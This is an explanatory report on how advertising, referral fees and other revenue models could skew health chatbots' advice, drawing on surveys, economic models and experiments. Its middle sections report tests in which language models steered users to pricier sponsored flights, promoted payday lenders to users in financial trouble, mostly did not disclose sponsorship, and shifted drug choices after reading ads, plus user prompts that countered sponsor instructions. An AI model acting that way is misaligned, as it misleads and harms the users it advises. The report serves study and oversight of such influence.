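# How the Revenue Models of Consumer Health Chatbots Could Skew Their Advice

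## How health chatbots are paid for, and how payment could reach the advice

A consumer health chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers health questions from the public. Some companies build a chatbot specifically for health and connect it to medical records or a smartwatch. Others offer a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people also ask about rashes, blood tests and drug doses. Both kinds run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Some of the companies' revenue comes from users. The rest can come from advertisers, clinics, drugmakers or the companies' own medical businesses, any of which may earn more from one medical answer than another.

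An adviser has a conflict of interest when they gain from advice that may not be best for the person who asked. A conflict need not change the advice. A surgeon who earns by operating may still tell a patient to go home. Commercial skew is a change in the advice caused by the company's financial interest rather than the user's medical situation. Conflicts are easy to find among health chatbots in 2026, but evidence of skew is recent and limited. Much of the reasoning about skew comes from economics, older medical businesses and tests of chatbots that sell other things.

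### How many people use them

The most detailed US figures come from KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation that surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. In the previous year, 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. The margin of error is 3 percentage points. More people used health professionals (80%) and search engines (68%), but many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the share of adults who get health information from AI is probably higher than 32%.

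People mostly ask general questions. For physical health, 27% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions, and 19% to explain a test or diagnosis. But 19% had used it to understand and compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Money matters most in those last two uses, because each leads to a choice that someone can profit from.

In KFF's June 2026 poll, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, according to *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026).

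Many of these people cannot easily check the answer with a professional. About one in five users told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for asking AI, as did one in three users with household incomes below $40,000. Only 58% of those who had asked about physical health, and 42% of those who had asked about mental health, later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

### Five revenue models

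A revenue model defines who pays the company, for what event, and how much. Subscriptions are the simplest model, but most users do not buy one. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. That gap explains much of why companies are drawn to other sources of revenue.

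| Revenue model | Who pays | Paid event | Advice the payment would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user | A month's or a year's access | Answers that please the user and give reasons to come back |
| Advertising | Any company that wants the user's attention | A thousand views, or a click | Longer conversations, and more of them on subjects that advertisers buy |
| Referral fees | The clinic, pharmacy, laboratory or seller that receives the user | A booking, visit or purchase | "Seek care now", and from a provider that pays |
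| Drug-company partnership | A drugmaker | A contract, a sponsored feature or a prescription | A drug over no drug, and the partner's brand over a rival or a generic copy |
| Sale of the owner's own services | The user or an insurer | A visit, a membership or a refill | Care from the owner's clinic or pharmacy |

The last column is a deduction from each payer's interest. It does not record what any company does.

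Companies behind well-known assistants already use three of the five revenue models. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) describes five products from large technology companies. Anthropic includes Claude for Healthcare in its paid Pro and Max plans, and Microsoft plans a subscription for Copilot Health. Amazon bundles its assistant with membership of One Medical, the clinic chain it owns, and the assistant can book visits there and coordinate prescription renewals through Amazon Pharmacy. ChatGPT Health is free, as is Verily Me, which comes from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI sells ads in the general version of ChatGPT, charging per thousand views or per click, as Qiu and Mei (2026) document in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

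Athni's account does not mention referral fees or money from drugmakers. Copilot Health links to directories where users can search for a clinician by location, insurance and language, and a service like this could charge referral fees. The closest evidence on both revenue models comes from telehealth and from software that doctors use.

Companies rarely see directly whether an answer earned them money, but they do see engagement metrics such as return visits, conversation length and thumbs-up ratings. Engagement raises revenue under most of the models in the table. Subscribers who keep coming back tend to renew, and longer conversations have room for more advertisements and more suggestions of a clinic or product. If a company pursues engagement, its chatbot's advice may therefore drift without anyone deciding anything about medicine, for instance towards comforting answers, or away from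 telling users that they need an examination and should stop typing and call their doctor. Pursuing engagement can also serve users, who have reason to return to a chatbot that helps them, but they are badly placed to know whether it did.

### Why a skew is hard to see

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the category, with repair services as a typical example, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) includes medical treatment in it. Only the seller knows what the customer needs. A patient whose sore throat clears up after a course of antibiotics cannot tell whether the drug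 was necessary.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways to exploit this: providing too little treatment, providing too much, and charging for an expensive treatment while providing a cheap one. They also cite signs that sellers respond to financial incentives. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Caesarean rates in the United States varied with the difference between what insurance programmes paid for caesarean and normal births. None of this evidence concerns chatbots, and overcharging has no clear counterpart when the answer is free. But the problems of too much and too little treatment also occur in triage, which is advice on how urgently to seek care and where. Over-triage sends people to more care than they need.

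Professional oaths and legal liability have long discouraged doctors from doing too little, and separating doctors from pharmacies has kept them from profiting by prescribing too much. A company that owns both the chatbot and the pharmacy brings medical advice and drug sales back together.

A chatbot's user has a further handicap, since the user sees only one answer. To find a skew, the user would need the answer that the same system would have given without the money. Qiu and Mei build their definition of commercial influence on exactly this comparison. In their notation the influence of a commercial intervention π on the chance that the system recommends product x is

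P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

where u stands for the user's preferences, c for the conversation, and ∅ for no intervention at all. Researchers can estimate the difference with a paired test, in which they ask the same question many times with and without the commercial element. Someone asking once, at night, about a child's fever cannot.

User satisfaction is also weak evidence of whether the advice is skewed. KFF found that 92% of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all users consider the information helpful. But health advice is a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge its quality even after receiving it, so they would report much the same satisfaction whether or not it was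 skewed. In the experiments that Qiu and Mei review, users often failed to notice advertisements that a model had placed within its reply, and sometimes rated such replies at least as highly as replies without advertisements.

Chatbots could also help patients by giving them cheap expert knowledge to check what a doctor or clinic proposes. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats medical advice from language models as part of the credence-goods market, in which sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. In a later simulation, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played four experts and four customers. Each customer had a large or a small problem with equal probability. An expensive treatment cured both and a cheap one cured only the small problem, but only the experts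 knew which problem each customer had. Experts given no objective tried to cheat when the rules allowed it, much like experts told to maximise their own earnings. Instructions to care about the customers' results nearly eliminated cheating in single encounters. The customers looked at prices and ignored the experts' incentives, and the experts did not learn to be honest over sixteen rounds. The game had no medical content and called its players "Player A" and "Player B", so it supports only the narrow conclusion that expert knowledge alone does not make a model act in the customer's interest, and that a few lines of instruction can change whether it does.

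### Five routes from the money to the answer

Payment could first affect the advice during training. Developers adjust a language model by rewarding some replies over others, and if the reward tracks approval, return visits or sales, the model shifts towards replies that bring them. One likely result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes the advice less accurate. Nobody has to write an instruction about any drug for this to happen, so an inspector would find none. Outsiders can also influence training by filling the web with text that favours their product. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, expects a growing financial incentive to do this as companies learn how to influence successive rounds of training. The chatbot's owner earns nothing from this and may be a victim of it.

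Payment could also reach the advice through the system prompt, the instructions that the operator gives a chatbot before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this route with flights. The system prompt encouraged but did not order the model to favour airlines that pay the company a commission. The model had to choose between a cheap ticket and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored ticket more than half of the time. Among the leading models of late 2025, the rate ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so the same instruction can have very different effects in different products.

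*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and found that a user could remove the preference for sponsored flights in every model by asking for a table, in a sentence or two of about thirty tokens. The remedy did not apply when the sponsored product was harmful. It may also work less well in medicine, because a table comparing two blood-pressure drugs helps only readers who can judge its contents, whereas a table of fares immediately shows which ticket is dearer.

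Payment can also influence advice through the context, which is all the text a model reads before it answers. Besides the system prompt and earlier messages, the context may include retrieved web pages, manufacturers' product descriptions, or advertisements. Computer scientists have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence parts of a generated reply. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no working product that publicly documented such an open auction. Sellers can still try to shape the pages a chatbot retrieves, and Qiu and Mei cite work on shopping agents in which changes to a seller's product description shifted market share.

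The fourth route changes which options the chatbot offers, while every sentence remains medically sound. A chatbot may correctly say that a sprained ankle could need an X-ray, then offer a single button that books a visit at its owner's clinic. It may compare three treatments and leave out physiotherapy. Such an omission is hard to catch because nothing the chatbot said is false, and a reader who does not know about the missing option will not ask for it.

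Finally, a company can sell advertising space beside an answer without changing the answer. This is the arrangement that large companies publicly describe. OpenAI states that it labels advertisements clearly, separates them visually from the reply, and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Microsoft places Copilot advertisements below the reply, while Anthropic has promised that Claude will carry no advertising. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a marketing company has already begun a cardiology campaign in ChatGPT for an academic medical centre. If the separation holds, advertisements cannot skew the text, but they can still influence where a worried reader clicks next, and the company still gains from longer conversations.

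### A simple model of the fee

Suppose a user could take treatment A or treatment B. The company earns a fee f if its chatbot recommends B, and nothing for A. B is worse for the user by an amount d, which puts extra cost, side effects and delay into dollars. Each dollar of harm costs the company w dollars in lost trust and legal liability. Recommending B brings in f and costs w × d, so the company favours B when

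f > w × d.

If the fee is $20 and w is 0.5, the company bears fifty cents for every dollar of harm, so it gains from recommending B as long as B is less than $40 worse for the user. If w is 2, the limit falls to $10. When the two treatments are equally good, d is zero, and any fee, even one cent, is enough to make B the more profitable recommendation. Stricter liability does not help in that case, because choosing B over the other treatment does the user no harm.

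Skew should therefore be most common when the options are nearly equivalent, such as two drugs of the same class or two clinics at the same distance. A company acting in its own financial interest would not skew its advice on chest pain. The drug-advertisement experiment in the next section found a pattern consistent with this. Each user loses little when the options are so similar, but a loss of $10 in each of a million conversations totals $10 million.

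The credence problem lowers w. Suppose that users and regulators trace one dollar of harm in a hundred to the chatbot, and that the company loses $50 for each dollar traced. Then w is 0.5 on average. If they trace only one in a thousand, w drops to 0.05, and the $20 fee outweighs any harm below $400. So when harm is hard to trace, the company can gain from skewing its advice in more cases than the near-ties.

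Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, work out the full version of this trade-off for financial products and health services. Their adviser believes with probability q that A suits the customer better than B, earns a commission f_A or f_B on whichever one the customer buys, and loses w if the customer ends up with the wrong one. The adviser recommends A when

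q ≥ 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w.

If the adviser gets $20 for B and nothing for A, and w is $100, the threshold is 0.6, so the adviser recommends B unless it is at least 60% sure that A is right. With w at $1,000, the threshold is 0.51. With w at $20, the adviser recommends B almost regardless of the evidence. This is the same inequality as before, with d now meaning the gap between the two probabilities of a good match. Inderst and Ottaviani allow w to come from several sources, including fines, the fear of losing future business, and a professional's real concern for the customer. A chatbot has no professional conscience, but its developers can train it to put the user first, which would have a similar effect.

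Only the difference between the commissions matters in this formula. If two equally efficient drugmakers compete for the same adviser, they end up paying the same commission and the advice is unbiased. But waiting a week has no sponsor, and a cheap generic may not have one either. Inderst and Ottaviani consider this case in *Financial Advice* (2012), where one of the two options is to buy nothing and any commission on the other biases the advice.

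The same article gives a reason why biased advice is so often free. Suppose customers wrongly believe that the advice is impartial. The adviser and the seller can then cut the charge for advice by a dollar and raise the product's price by enough that customers feel no worse off. Because customers underestimate how often the adviser will steer them to the product, the higher price brings in, on average, more than the dollar the firms gave up. Competition does not correct this, because an honest adviser who charges openly looks like a worse deal. It is unclear whether chatbot users are as trusting, but 69% of those who use AI for physical health told KFF that they trust it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information.

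Commissions can also be useful when customers expect them. They can reward an adviser for finding out which specialised product fits, as Inderst and Ottaviani argue in *How (not) to pay for advice* (2011), and they can steer buyers towards the seller with lower costs. A company that earned a fee when its chatbot matched a patient to the right specialist might put more effort into the matching.

This arithmetic assumes that a company can set its chatbot's advice exactly where profit is highest, but a system prompt gives less precise control. In the flight tests, the sponsored ticket cost nearly twice as much, so d was far from zero, and most models recommended it anyway. When Wu and colleagues made the sponsor a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 still recommended the loan in 71% of trials. A careless instruction could make a health chatbot skew its advice well beyond the point that is most profitable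 for its owner.

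## An experiment: drug advertisements placed before medical questions

In the flight tests, the system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines. A chatbot that carries advertising may never receive such an instruction, but the advertisement may still be part of its model's input. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, tested whether the advertisement alone is enough to change medical advice. Their paper, "Ad-verse Effects", appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. Its first author, Mahmud Omar, is a physician who studies the safety of generative AI in clinical care.

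### The same case, with and without an advertisement

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a paired test in which researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Sometimes they gave a model only the case, and sometimes they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before it. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same.

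According to the Swiss physician Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, the models were the February 2026 versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, each model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. The advertisement described its product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

The team analysed 258,559 responses, about 650 for each pairing of a model with a case. That is enough to estimate precisely how these models handle these cases. The results are a weaker guide to other illnesses, because the study used only 33 cases, and a different 33 might give a larger or smaller average.

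Shryock reports that the US National Institutes of Health supported the study, but Jeannot writes that it had no funding and that its authors declared no conflicts of interest.

### What the advertisement changed

Advertisements raised the share of responses in which the models chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This means about one in five of the answers that would have named another drug switched to the advertised one.

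In four pairings of a model with a case, the advertised drug went from 0% of responses to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. Such a jump looks like the work of an overwhelming influence, but a modest one can produce it. Suppose a model scores two drugs and picks the advertised one with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s₁ − s₂))),

where s₁ is the score of the advertised drug, s₂ is the score of its rival, and k measures how strictly the model follows the scores. Let the advertised drug start one point behind, and let the advertisement add two points. If k is 1, P rises from 27% to 73%. If k is 10, the same two points take P from almost 0% to almost 100%. The four extreme cases may therefore be near-ties in which a model that nearly always gives the same answer switched to the other one.

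Models do repeat themselves in this way when they name drugs. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's announcement *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) describes a separate study of about 880,000 recommendations from five models. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but a single product took first place in 97.5% of cases on average. The models also tended to recommend brand-name drugs over generics, which could raise spending on medicines.

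That study did not involve advertisements, so an answer given without one is not necessarily neutral. The Mount Sinai comparison measures only the effect of adding an advertisement, not whether the original 35% was the right share for these patients. An advertisement could in principle move a model towards a better or cheaper drug.

The average also combines very different results. Jeannot reports that the advertisement raised the drug's share by more than 20 percentage points in all three of Google's Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

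Readers would have had little warning of the advertisements' influence. In a subset where the models wrote free text, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement. The rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, which the advertisements had not clearly influenced. The confidence that models expressed in their answers also did not change.

The models repeated the advertisement's content more often than they mentioned the advertisement. Responses that chose the promoted drug contained 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. Some of that gap would exist even without copying, because an answer recommending a heart drug and an advertisement for it will both list its benefits. A fairer measure of copying would compare answers that chose the same drug with and without the advertisement.

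### Why a check against guidelines would miss the shift

The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. The shift often happened among treatments that were all clinically appropriate. Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) reports an influence "even when multiple treatment options were clinically appropriate". Given the null results, "mainly when" would be more accurate than "even when".

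Researchers usually grade medical answers one at a time, against clinical guidelines. Suppose the guidelines accept drugs A, B and C for a patient and reject D. Without an advertisement, a model picks A in 35 answers out of 100, B in 40, C in 20 and D in 5. With an advertisement for A, it picks A in 48, B in 31, C in 16 and D in 5. The model scores 95% both times, so the grader would have to compare the two sets of answers to notice the shift towards A. Omar told Shryock that the influence "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations".

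A patient may still be worse off, because two drugs that a guideline treats as equals can differ in price, side effects, or how often the patient has to take them.

The results fit the earlier prediction that skew should be most common when the options are nearly equivalent, but the cause is different. That prediction assumed a company weighing a fee against what it would lose by harming users. In the experiment, nobody offered the models a fee, and no company chose how far to skew the advice. The likelier explanation is that the models' medical training was strong enough for them to reject a bad drug but gave them little basis for choosing between two good ones. If so, the patients most exposed would be those with illnesses for which the evidence is thin, because a model has weaker grounds for resisting a confident claim there than it does with unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs.

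This also means an advertisement could skew the advice without anyone at the chatbot company intending it. The company would only have to sell the ad space and let the model read the ads.

### When the owner asks for the sale

Wu and colleagues tested a more deliberate arrangement, in which the owner tells the model who the sponsors are. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that any existing bias toward a brand would not distort the result. On average, the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor.

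The size of the commission mattered much less than the customer's wealth. Andreas Maier and four colleagues repeated the experiments in *Just Ask for a Table* and varied both with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. If health chatbots behave the same way, accepting smaller fees would not make their advice much safer, because the model's answers depend on whether it is told about a sponsor and hardly at all on the size of the fee.

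In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and wanted to book. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The medical equivalent would be a patient who asks how to take a prescribed statin and gets a suggestion to consider another brand. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when models raised the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus omitted the disclosure 98% of the time, though it had one of the lowest rates of recommending the sponsored ticket.

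The loan test comes closest to measuring whether a model would recommend something harmful. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could have fully followed that instruction without ever naming a lender. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested one in at most 1% of trials, while every other model that Wu and colleagues tested on this task did so in at least 60%.

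*Just Ask for a Table* reports even higher figures: 200 out of 200 trials for two OpenAI models, and 958 out of 1,000 for ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These figures are best read as upper limits, because the team counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, which would include a reply warning the user against payday loans. The team checked 30 random replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 is too few to support that. Even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the true error rate could be close to 10%.

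### Asking for a table first

Maier and colleagues also looked for ways an ordinary user could counter the sponsor's instruction. In the flight test, they left that instruction in place and added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table gives the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
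|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Stop acting for the booking site and advise me independently | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Put all flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The starting figure is uncertain because it depends on a second model, which read each reply and decided which flight it recommended. The open-weight models' figure rose from 46.9% to 71% when a smaller model judged the same replies. The result for the table request stayed between 1.0% and 1.9% with all three judges the team tried.

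The successful request asked for a table and also told the model how to choose. The request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule contained nearly the same rule without the table, and it worked almost as well on the open-weight models. The rule may therefore explain much of the successful request's effect.

That makes the remedy harder to apply in medicine, where a patient has no rule as simple as "the cheapest acceptable flight". The model was also given the fares and only had to copy them. To fill in a table of drugs, it would have to supply the benefits and side effects itself, perhaps from the advertisement. A patient could still ask for every suitable option, including generics and no treatment, which might reveal an alternative that the first answer left out. Neither the Mount Sinai accounts nor the flight studies report testing that request against a drug advertisement.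 The flight team did not try its requests on the loan case either.

An instruction from the chatbot's owner was less reliable than a request from the customer. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its sponsored rate fell from 45% to 26%, whereas the customer's request for a table reduced it to zero. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to put only the customer first. An owner who adds a sentence about patients' interests to the system prompt would have to check that it works.

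### How much carries over from flights and loans

An October 2026 review, *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, cautions that studies from outside medicine show measurable commercial influence on models but do not indicate how large it would be in health. In one of those studies, models that recommended AI products ranked their owners' products only about 0.2 positions higher than test results justified. The review found two consumer health studies relevant to commercial influence, and neither demonstrated systematic steering.

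The Mount Sinai paper came out the following month and fills part of that gap. It shows that commercial text can change a choice of drug, though not that any company is steering its users.

Being swayed by an advertisement and obeying an owner may also be separate weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight in 37% of trials, well below most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, yet Google's models shifted the most in the drug experiment. Claude's newer models did comparatively well in both. The comparison is rough because some of the model versions differed, but it is still a good reason not to approve a health chatbot based on a shopping test.

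The loan results are the hardest to reconcile with the drug experiment, because most models promoted a harmful loan product, while drug advertisements did not clearly lead them to recommend bad drugs. Perhaps models are more careful with medical advice than with financial advice, or perhaps an instruction from the owner influences them more than an advertisement does. The missing experiment would name a drugmaker as a sponsor in the system prompt, then have the model advise a patient for whom that company's drug is a poor choice.

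### From the experiment to a real chatbot

The Mount Sinai result depends on the advertisement being in the model's context. If a company shows advertisements beside the answer and never passes them to the model, as OpenAI says it does, the result does not apply to its product.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*, reports that Google has begun to allow advertisements for certain pharmaceutical products in AI Mode and AI Overviews, two search features that answer questions with AI-written text. The large shifts in the Gemini models would matter in these features only if the model reads the advertisements before it writes its answer. The experiment may be a better guide to what happens when a chatbot retrieves a manufacturer's page from the web, although the chatbot would usually retrieve several other pages too.

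Real conversations differ from the test in other ways. The researchers used a single advertisement and a single question, with four drugs to choose from. Someone who writes that their heartburn is back gives no list of drugs, so an advertisement might have more influence by introducing a drug's name, or less because the model can recommend no drug at all. Rival advertisements might cancel each other out. Follow-up questions could expose a weak preference, and Jeannot advises doctors to ask the model for alternatives and for its reasons. But these questions could also entrench the preference if the model keeps defending its first answer.

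The models were also nine months old when the paper appeared. Newer models may resist advertisements better, but that isn't certain. In the flight tests, larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend that developers test their systems with and without promotional content. A company or regulator could repeat this test for each new version.

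The researchers examined only the model's answers, not whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. For a prescription drug, a doctor still has to agree and may well prescribe something else, and the patient may never raise the subject. Nobody has yet measured how many of the additional recommendations would lead to a purchase, or what those purchases would cost.

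## Advertising in ChatGPT and its rules for health

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, with logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month plan. At first, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", including health and mental health, according to the post that announced the test, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

That rule lasted about two months. In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical advice, and in July it clarified which kinds of health company could advertise. The November 20 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) still bars ads from some personal conversations about health, but not from health conversations in general. When Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* compared the February post with the ad policy in August, the post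 still had its original wording, so anyone who relied on it would have expected stricter rules than the ones in force.

The advertising business grew quickly over the same months. Babu (2026), in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, reported that the pilot reached that level in six weeks, with over 600 advertisers. Annualized revenue reached $1 billion by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this figure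 came just after Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping, and may not last.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

When someone asks ChatGPT how home blood-pressure monitors differ, one system writes the answer while another looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system works. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to search for matching ads. A language model trained to find ads also reads the conversation and picks out candidates. Filters remove ads that break OpenAI's rules, miss the advertiser's target audience or duplicate another ad, and further checks cover relevance and engagement. An auction then determines which ad appears and what it costs. A final check can still suppress an ad that is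 inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, a help page for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. In the usual form of such an auction, each ad gets a score and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up:

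score = bid × relevance

price = runner-up's score / winner's relevance.

If a maker of blood-pressure monitors bids $3 and its ad has a relevance of 0.9, the score is 2.7. A hospital that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 scores 2.0. The monitor maker wins and pays 2.0 / 0.9, or $2.22, if the user clicks. But if the hospital raises its bid to $7, its score rises to 2.8, and it wins and pays $6.75 per click. Relevance gives the better match an advantage, but a company that earns enough from each new customer can still win by bidding more. OpenAI's formula may include other factors. OpenAI says it aims to maximise value for both users and advertisers, but the factors it names are relevance, expected outcomes and bids, and none of these directly measures whether a product would be good for the user's health.

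OpenAI says that ads are separate from answers, meaning that they run on different services, models and code. The ad system processes the conversation, but the model that writes the answer does not receive the ad. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, says that by default ChatGPT does not have access to the ads on the screen. If so, an ordinary answer avoids the problem the Mount Sinai team found.

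A user cannot confirm this from a single answer, but an outside researcher could test it by asking the same medical questions with ads on and off and comparing the answers. Free-plan users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and tools.

### Which health companies may advertise

OpenAI approves health advertisers case by case, and generally only in the United States. Its November policy lists nine eligible categories:

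- hospitals and urgent-care clinics
- medical tests and other ways of diagnosing illness
- health insurance
- dentistry
- eye care, including products such as glasses
- dietary supplements
- health apps, wearables and medical devices for consumers
- cosmetic procedures that are only minimally invasive
- campaigns that raise awareness of a disease without arguing for a policy

The list does not include prescription drugs or over-the-counter medicines. The policy also prohibits ads for unapproved medical products, experimental therapies, high-risk procedures and products that exploit distress or worries about body image.

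OpenAI may also allow ads for a supplement by treating it as a general wellness product, provided that major retailers sell it widely and the ad makes no medical claims. US law allows companies to sell supplements without first proving that they work. The rules therefore allow ads for some products that nobody has had to check for effectiveness, while excluding drugs that regulators have checked. In the Mount Sinai experiment, ads did not clearly push the models towards unsupported supplements, but ChatGPT shows ads directly to users, who may be easier to persuade than the models.

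Hospitals have already started buying ads in ChatGPT. In November 2026 WebMD Ignite, a marketing business owned by the health-information company WebMD, introduced a service that runs ChatGPT ad campaigns for groups that own hospitals and clinics. Its first reported campaign promotes cardiology at an academic medical centre. At $4 a click, a thousand clicks would cost $4,000, which a US hospital could recover from one heart operation.

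ChatGPT may correctly explain that a family doctor can assess mild palpitations, while a hospital's ad below the answer offers an appointment with a specialist. The hospital gains if readers choose the specialist. Some of those readers will get more care than they need, and others will get a diagnosis that a family doctor would have missed. WebMD Ignite's campaign is documented, but there is no documentation of how it affects where patients go.

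Companies that sell weight loss and wellness products also advertise in ChatGPT. In October, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported early results for WeightWatchers, which paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through its usual search advertising. The figure comes from an advertising measurement firm, but if it is typical, more health companies will want to advertise there.

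### Which conversations are off limits

OpenAI does not show ads, even from approved advertisers, in conversations about "a sensitive health condition" that affects the user, a relative or a close friend. It also excludes conversations in which a specific person is in significant mental distress, those about a suicide or self-harm crisis, and those that show an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Its software classifies conversations by their main subject and by whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. An ad can still appear when an excluded subject is mentioned only in passing, and can be withheld even if the subject is presented as fiction or education.

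Suppose a user asks which blood-pressure monitor is easiest for a 70-year-old to operate, and mentions that it's a gift for their mother, whose readings have been a little high. The user wants to compare cuffs, screens and prices, and the mother's blood pressure is only a passing reference, so the published wording would probably allow an approved device maker to advertise below the answer.

A week later the same user writes that their mother, who has kidney disease, has had very high readings for two days and now has a severe headache, and asks whether to take her to hospital. Her condition is serious and the whole subject of the conversation, so no ad should appear, not even from a nearby hospital. This protection is important because a frightened user is likely to click on whatever offers help first.

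In cases between these two, whether an ad can appear depends largely on what OpenAI considers "sensitive". If a user writes that hay fever keeps them awake, OpenAI might not consider that a sensitive health problem, and a company that sells allergy tests could then advertise below the answer. The help page for users describes the excluded subject more broadly, as "personal health", which would seem to cover hay fever.

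When users leave personalised ads on, the ad system can draw on earlier chats and on ChatGPT's memory. On its help page, OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive health information, but it does not say there whether its own system may use that information to choose an ad. The conversation about the mother's kidney disease could not carry an ad, but it might conceivably influence which ad appears beside a request for low-salt recipes the following week.

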